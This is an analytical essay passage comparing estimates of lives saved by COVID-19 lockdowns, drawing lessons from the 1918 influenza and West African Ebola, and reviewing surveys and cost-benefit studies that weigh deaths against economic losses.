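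Strictness was also only part of what separated one country from another. *Evaluating the COVID-19 responses of Belgium, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden*, a 2025 modelling study, applied the day-by-day fall in transmission in each of six countries to the other five. Sweden's response produced the most deaths in every country, and would have led to about seven times as many first-wave deaths in the Netherlands as actually occurred. The Netherlands had the best response, although it never ordered people to stay at home that spring. Germany's response ranked second worst, but few Germans had died because the country had fewer infections when the wave began. A delay of three days roughly doubled a country's deaths.

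These figures include everything that reduced transmission, voluntary or not, so they don't isolate the effect of the law. They do suggest that how quickly people changed their behaviour mattered a great deal. A population that was afraid from the start might do better under mild rules than a complacent one under strict rules imposed a week later.

### Three million deaths averted, or six thousand

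Estimates of how many deaths the lockdowns of spring 2020 prevented differ by a factor of about 500. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, estimated 3.1 million in 11 European countries by 4 May. Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024), in *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, estimated about 6,000 in all of Europe by the end of June.

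Flaxman and colleagues worked backwards from recorded deaths to estimate how many people each infected person went on to infect. That number averaged 3.8 at first and fell to 0.66 by early May. Their model allowed it to change only when a government introduced a measure, so if people had grown cautious on their own a few days earlier, the model attributed the effect to the measure. To estimate the deaths averted, they assumed that without any measures each infected person would have kept infecting as many people as at the start.

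The 11 countries had about 375 million people, so 3.1 million deaths would have been more than 0.8 per cent of the population within about two months. People would very likely have met less while that happened. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that transmission would have fallen even without government action and that their comparison therefore overstated the deaths. They also left out the effect of overwhelmed hospitals, which would have raised the number of deaths.

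Herby and colleagues used a very different comparison. They pooled studies of places with stricter and milder rules, and estimated that the average lockdown prevented 3.2 per cent of deaths compared with official advice alone. In this comparison, people already know about the virus, their government has told them to keep apart, and many are doing so. They also count any compulsory measure as a lockdown, even a mask rule, and accept that some compulsion may have been necessary to alarm people in the first place.

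The 3.2 per cent figure is also less precise than it looks. The estimates in the eight studies behind it range from 35 per cent fewer deaths to 12 per cent more, and the average gives most weight to the studies with the smallest stated margins of error, which can still be wrong. The unweighted average is 8.9 per cent fewer deaths, or 18,000 fewer in Europe. In Herby, Jonung and Hanke's *Did lockdowns work?*, the figure based on studies of specific measures is 10.7 per cent, or 23,000 fewer deaths.

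The choice of studies matters too. Herby and colleagues excluded forecasting models such as Flaxman's, for good reason, but they also excluded studies that looked only at the timing of lockdowns. They argued that including well-timed lockdowns would make the average one look better than it was. That is fair for judging what governments did in 2020, but less useful for judging what a prompt lockdown could do, particularly if a three-day delay can double the death toll.

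The Nordic figures suggest that Herby's estimate of 6,000 deaths prevented across Europe is too low. About 17 million people live in Denmark, Finland and Norway. If they had died at Sweden's excess rate in 2020, those three countries alone would have had about 11,000 more deaths. That figure covers the whole year, and the rules were not the only difference from Sweden, but it is still hard to reconcile with 6,000 for all of Europe. Compulsory measures in the first wave probably prevented many more deaths than Herby's estimate and far fewer than Flaxman's.

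### Influenza in 1918

The 1918 influenza was several times as deadly as COVID-19 to those who caught it. Patterson and colleagues give a fatality rate of 2 to 3 per cent, though their figures of 500 million infections and 17 to 50 million deaths imply 3.5 to 10 per cent. Many of the dead were healthy people between 15 and 40, the group least at risk from COVID-19.

People stayed away from shops. In October 1918 the *Arkansas Gazette* reported that merchants in Little Rock had lost between 40 and 70 per cent of their business, though illness and closures caused some of the loss. The public also had trouble judging the danger. Patterson and colleagues note that American health officials played down the epidemic and that the Italian government made a Milan newspaper stop printing the daily death toll.

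Cities also imposed restrictions, usually for a short time. In a 2007 study of 43 American cities, Howard Markel and colleagues found that the most common combination was closing schools and banning public gatherings, typically for about four weeks. In San Francisco, most people wore masks during the severe autumn wave, although the police arrested hundreds who did not. The city's Anti-Mask League formed only in January 1919, when officials brought the rule back for a smaller wave. Opponents argued that the evidence for masks was poor and that the rule violated their constitutional rights, much as opponents did in 2020. Resistance in San Francisco grew as the danger fell, though a single city is weak evidence of a general pattern.

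In March 2020 the economists Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner argued that these restrictions had even helped the economy. Using the same cities, they estimated that acting ten days earlier raised manufacturing employment by about 5 per cent after the pandemic, and that keeping measures in place for 50 more days raised it by 6.5 per cent. They reasoned that the disease itself damaged the economy, so a city that controlled it would recover faster.

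Andrew Lilley, Matthew Lilley and Gianluca Rinaldi replied within weeks that the cities with longer restrictions had already been growing faster before 1918. Many of them were in the West, where the population was rising quickly. Once they allowed for this earlier growth, the estimated effect of the restrictions was close to zero, but too uncertain to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. In the version they published in 2022, Correia, Luck and Verner made the more modest claim that economic disruption was similar in strict and lenient cities, and that fast, strict measures halved the peak death rate.

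The critique is convincing about the supposed economic gain. The later claim is easier to believe, and it also fits the Danish and Swedish spending figures. But closing schools, theatres and churches for a month is much less disruptive than the lockdowns of 2020, so the low cost of the 1918 restrictions does not show that the later ones were cheap. The effect on deaths is also open to dispute. Herby and colleagues point out that cities hit late in 1918 had lower death rates regardless of when they acted, perhaps for reasons unrelated to their measures.

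### Ebola in West Africa

Ebola is closer to plague in deadliness than either of these diseases. The epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014 and 2015 caused more than 28,600 recorded cases and 11,300 deaths. Early in the epidemic, about 70 per cent of patients whose outcome was known died. The virus spreads through the body fluids of people who are ill or have just died, so the relatives who nursed the sick and washed the dead for burial were most at risk.

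Most people accepted severe restrictions during the Ebola epidemic. In September 2014 Sierra Leone ordered its population of about six million to stay at home for three days while volunteers went from house to house, and the great majority did. Many communities went further on their own initiative by checking strangers and isolating households with a sick member. Liberia's epidemic began to subside before most of the foreign treatment centres were ready. The *New York Times* reported in 2015 that the 11 units built there by the American military had treated only 28 Ebola patients in total. Safer burials and better care for patients helped to end the epidemic, as well as these changes in behaviour.

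Some people also resisted violently. On 16 August 2014, residents of West Point, a crowded slum in Monrovia, the Liberian capital, ransacked a holding centre for Ebola patients. Many were angry that the authorities had brought sick people into their neighbourhood from elsewhere. Four days later the government sealed off the slum with soldiers and barbed wire. Tens of thousands of residents, many of them living on each day's earnings, could not get out to work or buy food. Crowds threw stones, troops opened fire and a 15-year-old boy died. The government lifted the cordon after ten days. In September, villagers at Womey in Guinea killed eight members of a team that had come to teach them about the disease, because they feared the team was spreading it.

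Many of those who attacked the holding centre in West Point wanted to keep Ebola away from their homes, and the villagers at Womey thought they were protecting themselves from infection. The people who rioted against the West Point cordon objected to being trapped with the disease and without food. A supporter of the tolerance view could cite West Point as proof that people will fight restrictions even when a disease kills most of its victims, but none of these groups was choosing a normal life with Ebola over a restricted life without it.

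Distrust probably did more than ignorance to keep people from taking precautions. Robert Blair, Benjamin Morse and Lily Tsai surveyed residents of Monrovia during the Ebola epidemic and found that people who distrusted the government were less likely to take precautions at home or obey its distancing rules, although they understood the symptoms and how the virus spread as well as anyone else. People who had suffered hardship in the epidemic also trusted the government less, so a badly supplied quarantine could make the next order harder to enforce. These are correlations, and hardship and distrust may have had common causes.

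People also found it much harder to refuse to touch a dying child, or to hand a parent's body to strangers in protective suits, than to avoid a market. Families hid the sick partly because so few patients came back from the treatment centres. More fear would not necessarily have made them cooperate, since they feared the centres as well as the disease.

People would probably resist distancing much less during an epidemic as deadly as plague than they did during COVID-19, at least if they could afford to stay at home and believed the warnings. Measures that separated families, or shut poor people in without food, could still provoke violence. People confined in plague cities complained of similar hardships, though they did not doubt that plague was deadly.

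### How much of the cost governments chose

Government orders explain about an eighth of the fall in American shop visits and about a seventh of the fall in Danish spending. On those figures, most of the early damage to consumer businesses did not result from government decisions.

The orders also account for less of the benefit, for the same reason. Someone who attributes seven eighths of the lost business to fear can't credit the orders with all the infections avoided because shops were empty. If costs and benefits shrink in the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same. Defenders of lockdowns sometimes arrive at a low cost by assuming that people would have stayed at home anyway, then arrive at a high number of lives saved by assuming that they would have gone out. Critics can make the opposite mistake by blaming the orders for the whole recession while crediting them with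 saving only 6,000 lives.

Governments were responsible for a larger share of other losses. Frightened parents might have kept some children at home for a few weeks, but a school that stayed closed for a year did so because officials kept it closed. Officials also closed borders and barred people from visiting the dying. Governments became responsible for more of the cost over time, because fear faded while many rules remained. Andersson's *Voluntary or mandatory restrictions?* found from European data for 2020 that the economic cost rose rapidly with each additional restriction, while excess deaths fell only slightly further. The low cost of the first Danish shutdown is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a long or very strict lockdown.

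It is hard to calculate a price per life even for the part that governments did choose. In March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London forecast around half a million deaths in Great Britain if nobody took precautions, and far fewer if the government suppressed the virus. Ministers who believed this thought they were preventing hundreds of thousands of deaths. If the orders prevented only a few thousand, each life saved cost far more than ministers had expected. That would show that the forecast misled them about what the orders would achieve, not that they were willing to pay so much per life.

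## What surveys and choice experiments show about trading deaths against restrictions

Ministers in 2020 did not know how many deaths their orders would prevent. In a survey, however, researchers can tell people how many deaths and how much hardship each policy would bring, then ask which policy they prefer. Researchers can also ask the people who would bear the hardship, which plague governments hardly ever did.

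On average, people surveyed during COVID-19 were willing to give up a good deal, but not everything, to prevent deaths, and they disagreed widely about how much. In the Netherlands, the value they put on a life was close to the one the government already used for road safety. This counts against both the view that the public would rather accept mass death than restrictions and the view that COVID-19 made people lose all sense of proportion. But no survey seems to have covered a disease as deadly as plague.

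### From choices to a rate of exchange

Few people can say how many lost incomes they would accept to prevent one death. In a discrete-choice experiment, people instead choose repeatedly between packages, and researchers infer from those choices how much weight people gave each part of a package.

Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter, in *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, surveyed Dutch adults on 22 April 2020, the morning after the prime minister announced that most of the lockdown would stay in place. Each of the 1,009 respondents who finished made nine choices between two policy packages for ending the lockdown. The packages were described only by their consequences, such as deaths, lasting injuries, children left behind at school, a one-off tax, and households losing more than 15 per cent of their income for more than three years, and not by measures for schools or restaurants. One package combined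 15,000 deaths and 200,000 lasting mental injuries with a tax of only €1,000 per household and a normal workload in hospitals.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with two made-up packages that differ in only two respects:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 8,000 | 18,500 |
| Households with a large, lasting loss of income | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |

1. From all the choices, Chorus and colleagues estimated how much each consequence reduced a package's appeal. The reduction was 0.572 points for every 10,000 deaths and 0.729 points for every million households that lost income.
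2. Policy A has 10,500 fewer deaths, which is worth 0.60 points. It has 600,000 more households losing income, which costs it 0.44 points. It is therefore 0.16 points ahead.
3. A standard formula turns that lead into a share of the vote: 1 / (1 + e^−0.16), or 54 per cent for Policy A.
4. Dividing the weight of one death by the weight of one household's loss gives the rate of exchange, which is about 78 households per death.

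People would split evenly over a policy that cost 78 households their income for each death it avoided. Policy A costs 57 households theirs per death avoided, so a majority chooses it.

Chorus and colleagues give the figure as 77, presumably because they did not round the weights first. By the same method, one death weighed as much as 18 children with a lasting educational disadvantage or 15 people with lasting mental health problems. People also gave 10,000 deaths the same weight as a tax of €2,912 per household. Across eight million households, that is €23 billion, or about €2.3 million per death, compared with the €2.6 million used by the Dutch road authority.

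The two prices are fairly consistent. If the losses of 77 households are worth €2.3 million, each household's loss is worth about €30,000. A household that earned €45,000 a year and lost 15 per cent of its income for three years would be about €20,000 poorer, and the survey described losses at least that large.

Respondents gave a one-step rise in hospitals' workload as much weight as 3,636 deaths. Some may have felt for the nurses, but others probably assumed that overloaded hospitals would cause deaths beyond the number listed in the package. If so, part of the weight they gave to workload was concern about deaths, and the €2.3 million estimate is too low.

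### Similar prices from different questions

A week later, nearly 30,000 Dutch people took part in a consultation on which restrictions to lift (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten 2021, *Public participation in crisis policymaking*). Participants saw eight options, such as reopening hairdressers and similar businesses or lifting all restrictions in the northern provinces, with estimates of the deaths, injuries and income losses each would cause or prevent. They could recommend any combination that raised pressure on the health service by no more than 50 per cent. The estimates varied from person to person, so the researchers could see how people's recommendations changed with the estimated number of deaths.

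Most people wanted some relaxation but not enough to overload the hospitals. They gave 100 deaths among people under 70 the same weight as 168 deaths among people over 70. The published weights also imply that preventing the death of one person over 70 was worth the income losses of about 67 households, and preventing a younger person's death was worth those of about 112. The earlier survey's figure of 77 falls between the two. The income estimate is imprecise, and this isn't fully independent confirmation because Mouter worked on both studies, although the two surveys asked quite different questions.

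*Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Filipe et al., 2022) uses 2,191 responses from Portugal about the first half of 2021. Respondents would accept losing 30 per cent of their income instead of 10 per cent to avoid 47 deaths a day, or about 8,500 over six months. Portuguese households had roughly €150 billion a year to spend, so losing a further 20 per cent for half a year would cost them €15 billion, or €1.8 million per death avoided. This assumes that respondents pictured everyone losing the same share of income, which the question may not have made clear.

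Belle and Cantarelli (2022), in *Your Money, Your Life, or Your Freedom?*, report an Italian experiment that seems to point the other way. Participants preferred avoiding a loss of income to reducing the number of victims by the same percentage, and this preference grew stronger as the losses grew larger. But the same percentage can represent very different stakes. If an epidemic kills one person in 500, cutting deaths by 10 per cent saves one person in 5,000. If everyone has an income of €25,000 and gives up 10 per cent of it, each life saved costs €12.5 million. Someone could refuse to pay that much and still value lives more highly than the Dutch respondents did.

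Reed, Gonzalez and Johnson's *Willingness to Accept Trade-Offs Among COVID-19 Cases* surveyed nearly 6,000 American adults in May 2020. About a quarter of them cared most about economic recovery, and would accept an extra 16 per cent of the population catching the virus to shorten the recovery from three years to two. At an infection fatality rate of 0.6 per cent, that would mean some 320,000 more deaths. Their choice looks less reckless when the economic loss is counted. If the extra year of slump cost 3 per cent of national output, around $600 billion, they were unwilling to pay about $2 million to prevent each death. But the survey described infections, not deaths, so they may not have had anything like 320,000 deaths in mind.

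### How much the restrictions themselves weighed

In most of these experiments, people minded the restrictions less than the economic damage, which counts against the tolerance view. The Portuguese respondents would accept a strict lockdown instead of mild rules if it prevented 24 deaths a day. They required about twice as many prevented deaths to accept losing another fifth of their income, and 101 a day to accept a rise in the share of people at risk of poverty from 25 to 45 per cent. If the harm from losing income is proportional to the amount lost, they considered a strict lockdown about as bad as losing a tenth of their income.

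Belle and Cantarelli also found that the length of the restrictions made little difference once people knew how much income and how many lives would be lost under each option. Length mattered more to Australians. In July and August 2020, during Melbourne's second lockdown, 1,046 of them chose between policies for an unnamed epidemic. On average they did not mind whether the rules were strict or mild, or whether they lasted one month or three, but they clearly disliked restrictions lasting six months or a year. They also preferred policies that tracked infected people and new arrivals with an electronic bracelet to policies without electronic tracking.

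The Australian respondents wanted short restrictions, which fits the idea of lockdown fatigue, but they also wanted few deaths, and the number of deaths was among the things that mattered most to them. A supporter of the tolerance view can fairly reply that accepting a year of restrictions is easy in an online survey, and that only a minority of Australians had by then lived under restrictions for more than a few months.

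Separating the restrictions from their consequences also makes the restrictions look milder than they were. Much of what people hate about a lockdown is the lost jobs, failing businesses and children falling behind. When a package lists these harms separately, the lockdown itself covers only the loss of freedom and company.

Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) asked about freedom more directly. Their paper *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* reports about 550,000 responses from 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. At the start, 77 per cent of people agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during such a crisis to protect the health and well-being of society. The share was 83 per cent in China, about 61 per cent in the United States and 42 per cent in Japan.

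Respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a statement like this, and it doesn't specify which rights, for how long or how many lives. In a smaller survey, however, Alsan and colleagues asked how many lives a policy would have to save, out of every 100 people who would otherwise die, for respondents to support it. The average answer was 49 for tracking the phones of infected people and 55 for tracking everyone's. These are demanding standards, since few of the measures taken in 2020 can be shown to have halved deaths on their own.

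Poorer people were less willing to give up rights than richer people in almost every country, and Black Americans were less willing than white Americans, although COVID-19 hit poorer people and Black Americans harder. The gap between the bottom and top income quarters was 14 percentage points. In Alsan's surveys, this gap was not because poorer people worried less about the disease. Poorer people may have expected the authorities to enforce the rules more harshly against them, as health officials did against the poor in plague cities.

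Fear made people more willing to give up rights. Worry rose with local deaths, and a typical rise in worry increased the share willing to give up rights by about 10 percentage points. To check that fear was the cause, Alsan and colleagues showed half of the people in the smaller survey how quickly infections multiply and what happens when hospitals fill up. Those people became more worried and more willing to give up rights. They accepted tracking of the sick if it saved 38 lives in 100, compared with 49 for the other half, and showed more interest in downloading a contact-tracing app. This agrees with what people did in 2020 and suggests that a deadlier disease would make the public more willing to accept restrictions, at least at first.

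### The disagreement behind the averages

Dutch respondents varied widely around the average of €2.3 million per death. Chorus and colleagues sorted them into three groups with similar patterns of choice. One group, a fifth of the sample, placed no detectable weight on deaths and strongly disliked taxes. Dividing each group's weight on deaths by its weight on taxes gives about €0.2 million per death for this group, €3.5 million for the second and €7.7 million for the third, which was half the sample. The last figure is only a rough guide because it implies a tax larger than any in the survey.

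Americans were just as divided. Reed and colleagues found that 37 per cent of their respondents would accept almost no additional infections for any economic gain. Another 13 per cent wanted businesses open immediately and would let more than a fifth of the country catch the virus rather than wait until July. *Public Preferences for Social Distancing Policy Measures* also found that nearly 14 per cent of respondents in Missouri wanted to go back to normal, and men were twice as likely as women to be in this group rather than the most cautious one.

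About a quarter of Reed's respondents preferred shops and gyms to stay closed until October whatever happened to infections. This makes little sense if they accepted the numbers they were given, since closing businesses without reducing infections would achieve nothing. They may have hoped that a treatment would arrive, or doubted that reopening was safe. Either way, their answers reflect what they expected as well as what they valued.

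The Dutch results suggest that older people demanded less protection than younger people, even though they had the most to lose. Men aged 18 to 25 with little education would accept income losses for 131 households to prevent one death, while highly educated women aged 66 to 74 would accept losses for only 75. How likely people thought they were to die of COVID-19 made no measurable difference. Perhaps many older people did not want their children and grandchildren to pay for their safety.

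This may be peculiar to the Netherlands or to the first weeks of the pandemic. Older Australians cared more about deaths than younger ones did. Filippin and Mantovani (2025), in *Moral preferences over health-wealth trade-offs*, found the same age pattern in Italy, Britain and the United States. In December 2021 they asked 2,490 people to make 25 choices each between scenarios with different numbers of deaths and lost jobs. The trade-off ranged from a quarter of a job to 100 jobs lost per life saved. People mostly chose fewer deaths, and those who were older, more left-wing or more averse to risk did so more often. Having had COVID-19 or lost a loved one to it made no clear difference.

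Filippin and Mantovani expected Italians to be the most protective of health, because Italy's restrictions had been the strictest of the three countries. Instead, Italians were the least protective and Americans the most, the reverse of the order we would expect if policy reflected the public's values. The three samples came from an online platform and may not represent their countries equally well. Still, the result suggests that it is risky to infer a nation's values from the severity of its lockdowns, and riskier to infer a medieval city's values from its restrictions.

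People could also reasonably disagree because COVID-19 was much more dangerous for some people than for others. The supplement to *Refining the role of behavioural and social sciences in pandemic response post-COVID-19*, a 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, sets out reasons for greater and lesser concern without endorsing either. Early in the pandemic, Americans aged 85 or over died of COVID-19 at about 630 times the rate of those aged 18 to 29.

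### Polls during the pandemic and in hindsight

Ordinary polls show a wider partisan divide than the choice experiments. In August 2020, when more than 170,000 Americans had died of Covid-19, CBS News and YouGov asked whether the number of deaths had been acceptable. Fifty-seven per cent of Republicans said it had, compared with 33 per cent of independents and 10 per cent of Democrats.

This poll is probably the best-known evidence that part of the public will accept mass death, but its question gave no alternative to compare the deaths with. A Republican who remembered the forecast of 2.2 million deaths in an unchecked epidemic could call 170,000 deaths acceptable without being indifferent to them. The poll was also taken in an election year, when calling the toll unacceptable would have sounded like criticism of President Trump.

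Democrats and Republicans were much closer three months earlier, when Reed and colleagues asked people to choose between infections and economic losses. The most cautious group included 44 per cent of Democrats, 40 per cent of Republicans and only 27 per cent of independents. Some of the difference between this result and August's may reflect a real change in opinion, since the parties' leaders had moved further apart over the summer. Still, the parties differed by four points on the trade-off and 47 on the verdict, which suggests that Americans disagreed more about how the government had done and what the measures would achieve than about how much a death matters.

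Support for the restrictions was high at first. In April 2020, AP-NORC found that 61 per cent of Americans thought the limits where they lived were about right, 26 per cent thought they did not go far enough, and 12 per cent thought they went too far. In Britain, 93 per cent of respondents to a YouGov poll in March 2020 supported the first lockdown.

Polls can exaggerate this support. In July 2021 an Ipsos poll for *The Economist* asked Britons which measures they would keep permanently, whatever the risk from COVID-19. About 40 per cent chose masks in shops and on public transport, and 19 per cent chose a 10 p.m. curfew. Many of those who chose the curfew were probably expressing general approval of caution and paid little attention to the word "permanently".

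A referendum is a better test than a survey because it has consequences. Chorus and colleagues hoped that some country would hold one on COVID-19 policy so that researchers could compare the result with their survey. Switzerland held three on its COVID-19 law. Voters approved the law with 60 per cent in favour in June 2021 and 62 per cent in November 2021, when the main dispute was over the certificate required to enter restaurants and other venues. They approved an extension with 62 per cent in favour in 2023. The votes were not about lockdowns, and the law also provided money for struggling businesses. But the results show that most voters, and not only the government, chose to keep some restrictions well into the pandemic's second year.

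Americans have become more critical of the restrictions since then. In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2025, 38 per cent thought there should have been fewer restrictions in their area, 18 per cent thought there should have been more and 44 per cent thought the level had been about right. About six in ten Republicans wanted fewer, compared with roughly one in seven Democrats. The share who thought the rules went too far had tripled since April 2020, though the later question covered the whole pandemic and not just its first weeks.

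Americans now know that they survived, that schools stayed closed for a long time and that many measures achieved less than officials promised, so their answers do not show that they value lives less than before. Even in hindsight, 62 per cent did not want fewer restrictions.

### Harm done while fighting the virus

The psychologists Maja Graso, Fan Xuan Chen and Tania Reynolds suspected that people were judging the harm done by restrictions too leniently. In *Moralization of Covid-19 health response* (2020), they asked Americans to judge public shaming, deaths and illnesses, and police abuse of power. Respondents found these harms more acceptable when they came from efforts to protect health from COVID-19 than from other efforts, such as reducing traffic deaths or protecting the economy.

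In a second experiment, New Zealanders each rated one of two research proposals that described their methods in equal detail. People thought the proposal questioning the country's policy of eliminating the virus was worse research than the one questioning abandoning that policy. Medical Xpress' *Study highlights 'moralisation' of COVID response and restrictions* (2020) describes this as a negative reaction to merely questioning the restrictions.

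Graso and her colleagues propose that the costs of fighting COVID-19 provoked less outrage because the fight had become a moral cause. The difference was greatest among liberals and people afraid of catching the virus. Chen told the University of Illinois News Bureau that conservatives were less outraged than liberals by arguments against restrictions, but more outraged when a scientist challenged a decision to keep businesses open.

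These experiments are good evidence for one part of the overpayment view, that people may have overlooked some costs of prevention. They don't show that people minded a death from the virus more than a death from the restrictions, because no participant had to compare the two. The University of Illinois' *Efforts to combat COVID-19 perceived as morally right* reports that the comparison was with the human costs of other protective measures.

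The results are also surprising given omission bias, which should have made people especially critical of deaths caused by restrictions. Enough moral support for a cause may override that bias. The Dutch choice experiment should be less affected by either problem, since it attributed deaths, injuries and lost incomes to the "corona crisis" and did not say which the government had caused.

### One hundred thousand deaths or one chance in 3,000

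How many deaths people say they would accept also depends on how the question describes them. Reason's *Covid-19, the Evil Genius, and How to Think about Societal Risks* starts from a puzzle the legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave his students, in which an evil genius offers society the car in exchange for 50,000 lives a year. Most people are reluctant to agree. Yet in a country of 300 million, 50,000 deaths a year is a one-in-6,000 risk for the average person, and people accept risks like that for convenience all the time.

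The post applies this to a COVID-19 measure that would save 100,000 Americans. Most people would probably refuse if asked whether they would sacrifice 100,000 people to avoid the measure. More of them might agree if asked whether they would accept a one in 3,000 chance of dying this year, or a 3 per cent increase in their existing risk, although both amount to about the same number of deaths.

Reason offers no survey showing that the answers would differ, but older experiments make it likely. In 1997 Kimihiko Yamagishi asked students to rate the risk from causes of death. They rated a cancer as riskier when told that it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. A large count can alarm people more than a larger risk, even if each additional death adds less to their feelings than the one before.

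Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as deaths rather than as lives saved. They described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes. One would certainly save 200. The other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22 per cent chose it.

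If 100,000 of 330 million Americans would die, each person faces, on average, a one in 3,300 chance of dying. Neither way of describing the risk is obviously the right one, and someone who weighs risks consistently should value preventing it equally under both. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, preventing the deaths is worth $1 trillion, or about $3,000 per person. A person who would refuse to pay $3,000 for their own safety but insists that the country spend $1 trillion needs to explain the difference.

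People can have good reason to answer the two questions differently, because the questions are not quite the same. A healthy 25-year-old asked about their own risk may think only of themselves, and their risk from COVID-19 was far below average. Asked about 100,000 deaths, they also have to consider their grandparents. The personal wording therefore favours the choice that suits people at low risk.

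Background information can move answers in either direction. Alsan and colleagues made people more willing to give up rights by telling them about exponential growth. In *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues told some of 8,206 people in five Western democracies how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to control the virus, which made them less willing to give up rights. Both pieces of information were relevant, so people were not necessarily wrong to change their minds. But a poll taken after a week of news about full hospitals will find different preferences from one taken after a week of news about police abuses.

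Results also depend on who answers. In the Dutch consultation, 20 per cent of a survey panel of 3,358 people wanted to reopen bars, restaurants and entertainment venues, and 45 per cent were against it. In a separate part of the consultation that was open to anybody, more people supported the idea than opposed it. This is a reason to be wary of the Twitter polls Caplan relied on, because their respondents had chosen to follow an economist with strong views.

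Even careful answers can be hard to interpret. Of the Dutch participants who wanted close relatives in different households to be allowed to meet, 69 per cent said the change would not affect them. Some wanted it for other people's sake, including one who had no family but thought that others must long to hold theirs. Many others said the change would make no difference because they were already breaking the rule.

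### No survey of a plague-scale death rate

The worst outcomes in the choice experiments were close to what people feared from COVID-19 at the time:

| Survey | Worst outcome offered | Approximate share of the population killed |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, April 2020 | 18,500 deaths | 0.1 per cent |
| United States, May 2020 | 20 per cent infected | 0.1 per cent, at a fatality rate of 0.6 per cent |
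| Australia, July to August 2020 | 5,000 deaths | 0.02 per cent |
| Portugal, first half of 2021 | 250 deaths a day | 0.4 per cent over six months |

The Black Death killed perhaps 40 per cent of Europeans, about 90 times the highest figure in the table. Actual deaths in Portugal soon exceeded the table's highest figure for a time, when the country recorded around 300 a day in late January 2021.

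No published survey appears to have asked people what they would give up to prevent deaths on the scale of plague. This is a serious gap for both popular arguments, since such a survey is the only direct way to find out what living people say they would prefer. In *Navigating Public Policy Responses to a Pandemic*, 547 adults chose between hypothetical future pandemics that differed in health risks, lost income and the risk of mental illness. Researchers could fill the gap fairly cheaply by running the same kind of survey with a disease that kills one person in ten, or two in five.

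Extending the existing results to a plague on the scale of the Black Death is guesswork. If preventing one death is worth a large, lasting loss of income for 77 households, then preventing about 104,000 Dutch deaths, or 0.6 per cent of the population, would be worth that loss for all eight million households in the country. A plague that killed two in five would kill seven million people, 67 times as many. If the ratio held even approximately, the average Dutch person would accept almost any economic sacrifice long before deaths approached the level of 1348.

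The rate at which people trade deaths against restrictions might not hold at much higher death tolls. Chorus and colleagues assumed that each additional death counts as much as the last, so their results can't show whether people become numb as the toll rises. Reed and colleagues tested this for infections and found that people's dislike of them rose roughly in a straight line as the share of the population infected went from 2 to 20 per cent. That is some evidence against numbing, but only within the range of an ordinary pandemic. Alsan's survey question about lives saved per 100 doesn't help either, because it doesn't specify whether 100 people would otherwise die or 100 million.

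Answers about a plague would also be less reliable than answers about COVID-19. The Dutch respondents had lived under a lockdown for five weeks and seen the death toll on the news every evening. Nobody taking a survey today has lived through an epidemic that killed half their neighbours, and people may be bad at predicting what they would do in one. They might overestimate how long they could stay indoors or underestimate how frightened they would be.

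## What a consistent weighing of lives against costs recommends

Economists can estimate what preventing an epidemic is worth even if nobody has surveyed people about it. They use the price of a small risk of death to put a value on each death, multiply that by the number of deaths, and compare the total with the cost of prevention. In 2020, economists using this method reached opposite conclusions about lockdowns, mostly because they put very different prices on a life. The method gives a clearer answer about preventing catastrophes before they start, but it doesn't work for a plague that is already killing two people in five.

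### Where the price of a life comes from

Suppose 10,000 workers each demand $1,000 more in pay to take a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year. Together they receive an extra $10 million, and on average one more of them dies. The value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million, although no worker has agreed to die for that sum.

Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies estimate the $1,000 mainly from the extra pay for dangerous jobs, and European agencies mainly from surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

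Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, valued years of life rather than lives, so a death at 85 counts for less than a death at 25. They started from an official American value of $7.4 million per life for people aged 25 to 55. A 40-year-old had about 40 years left, which made each year worth $185,000, or six times what the average American then consumed in a year. By 2020 average consumption had risen to $45,000, so at the same ratio a year of life was worth $270,000. They estimated that COVID-19 victims would otherwise have lived another 14.5 years, which puts each death at $3.9 million. The method assumes that a year is worth the same at 80 as at 30.

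Britain's National Health Service (NHS) uses a much lower figure. NICE, which advises it on treatments, generally sets a limit of £30,000 for each extra year of life in full health, and counts a year in poor health as a fraction of one. This limit is a rule for rationing a health budget and isn't based on what people would pay to live longer.

### Opposite verdicts on the lockdowns of 2020

Thunström, Newbold and colleagues (2020), in *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve*, simulated the American Covid-19 epidemic with and without measures that cut contacts by 38 per cent. In the simulation, the measures reduced deaths from 2.18 million to 0.94 million. Valued at $10 million each, the 1.24 million lives saved were worth $12.4 trillion. The measures cost $7.2 trillion in lost output over 30 years, leaving a net benefit of about $5.2 trillion.

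Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020), in *Stay at Home, Protect the National Health Service, Save Lives*, reached the opposite conclusion about Britain's lockdown of March to June 2020. Miles set out the case most favourable to the lockdown in VoxEU's *UK lockdown balancing costs against benefits*. If the lockdown saved 440,000 people, and each gained ten years in full health valued at £30,000 a year, the benefit was £132 billion. The lowest plausible cost was 9 per cent of national output, or about £200 billion. On assumptions Miles and colleagues thought more realistic, the costs were over five times the benefits.

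Iwamoto (2021), in *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, put the two studies on the same footing:

| | Thunström and colleagues (US) | Miles and colleagues (UK, best case) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $21,831 | £2,986 |
| Lives saved per 1,000 people | 3.75 | 6.58 |
| Cost per life saved | $5.8 million | £454,000 |
| Value placed on each life | $10 million | £300,000 |

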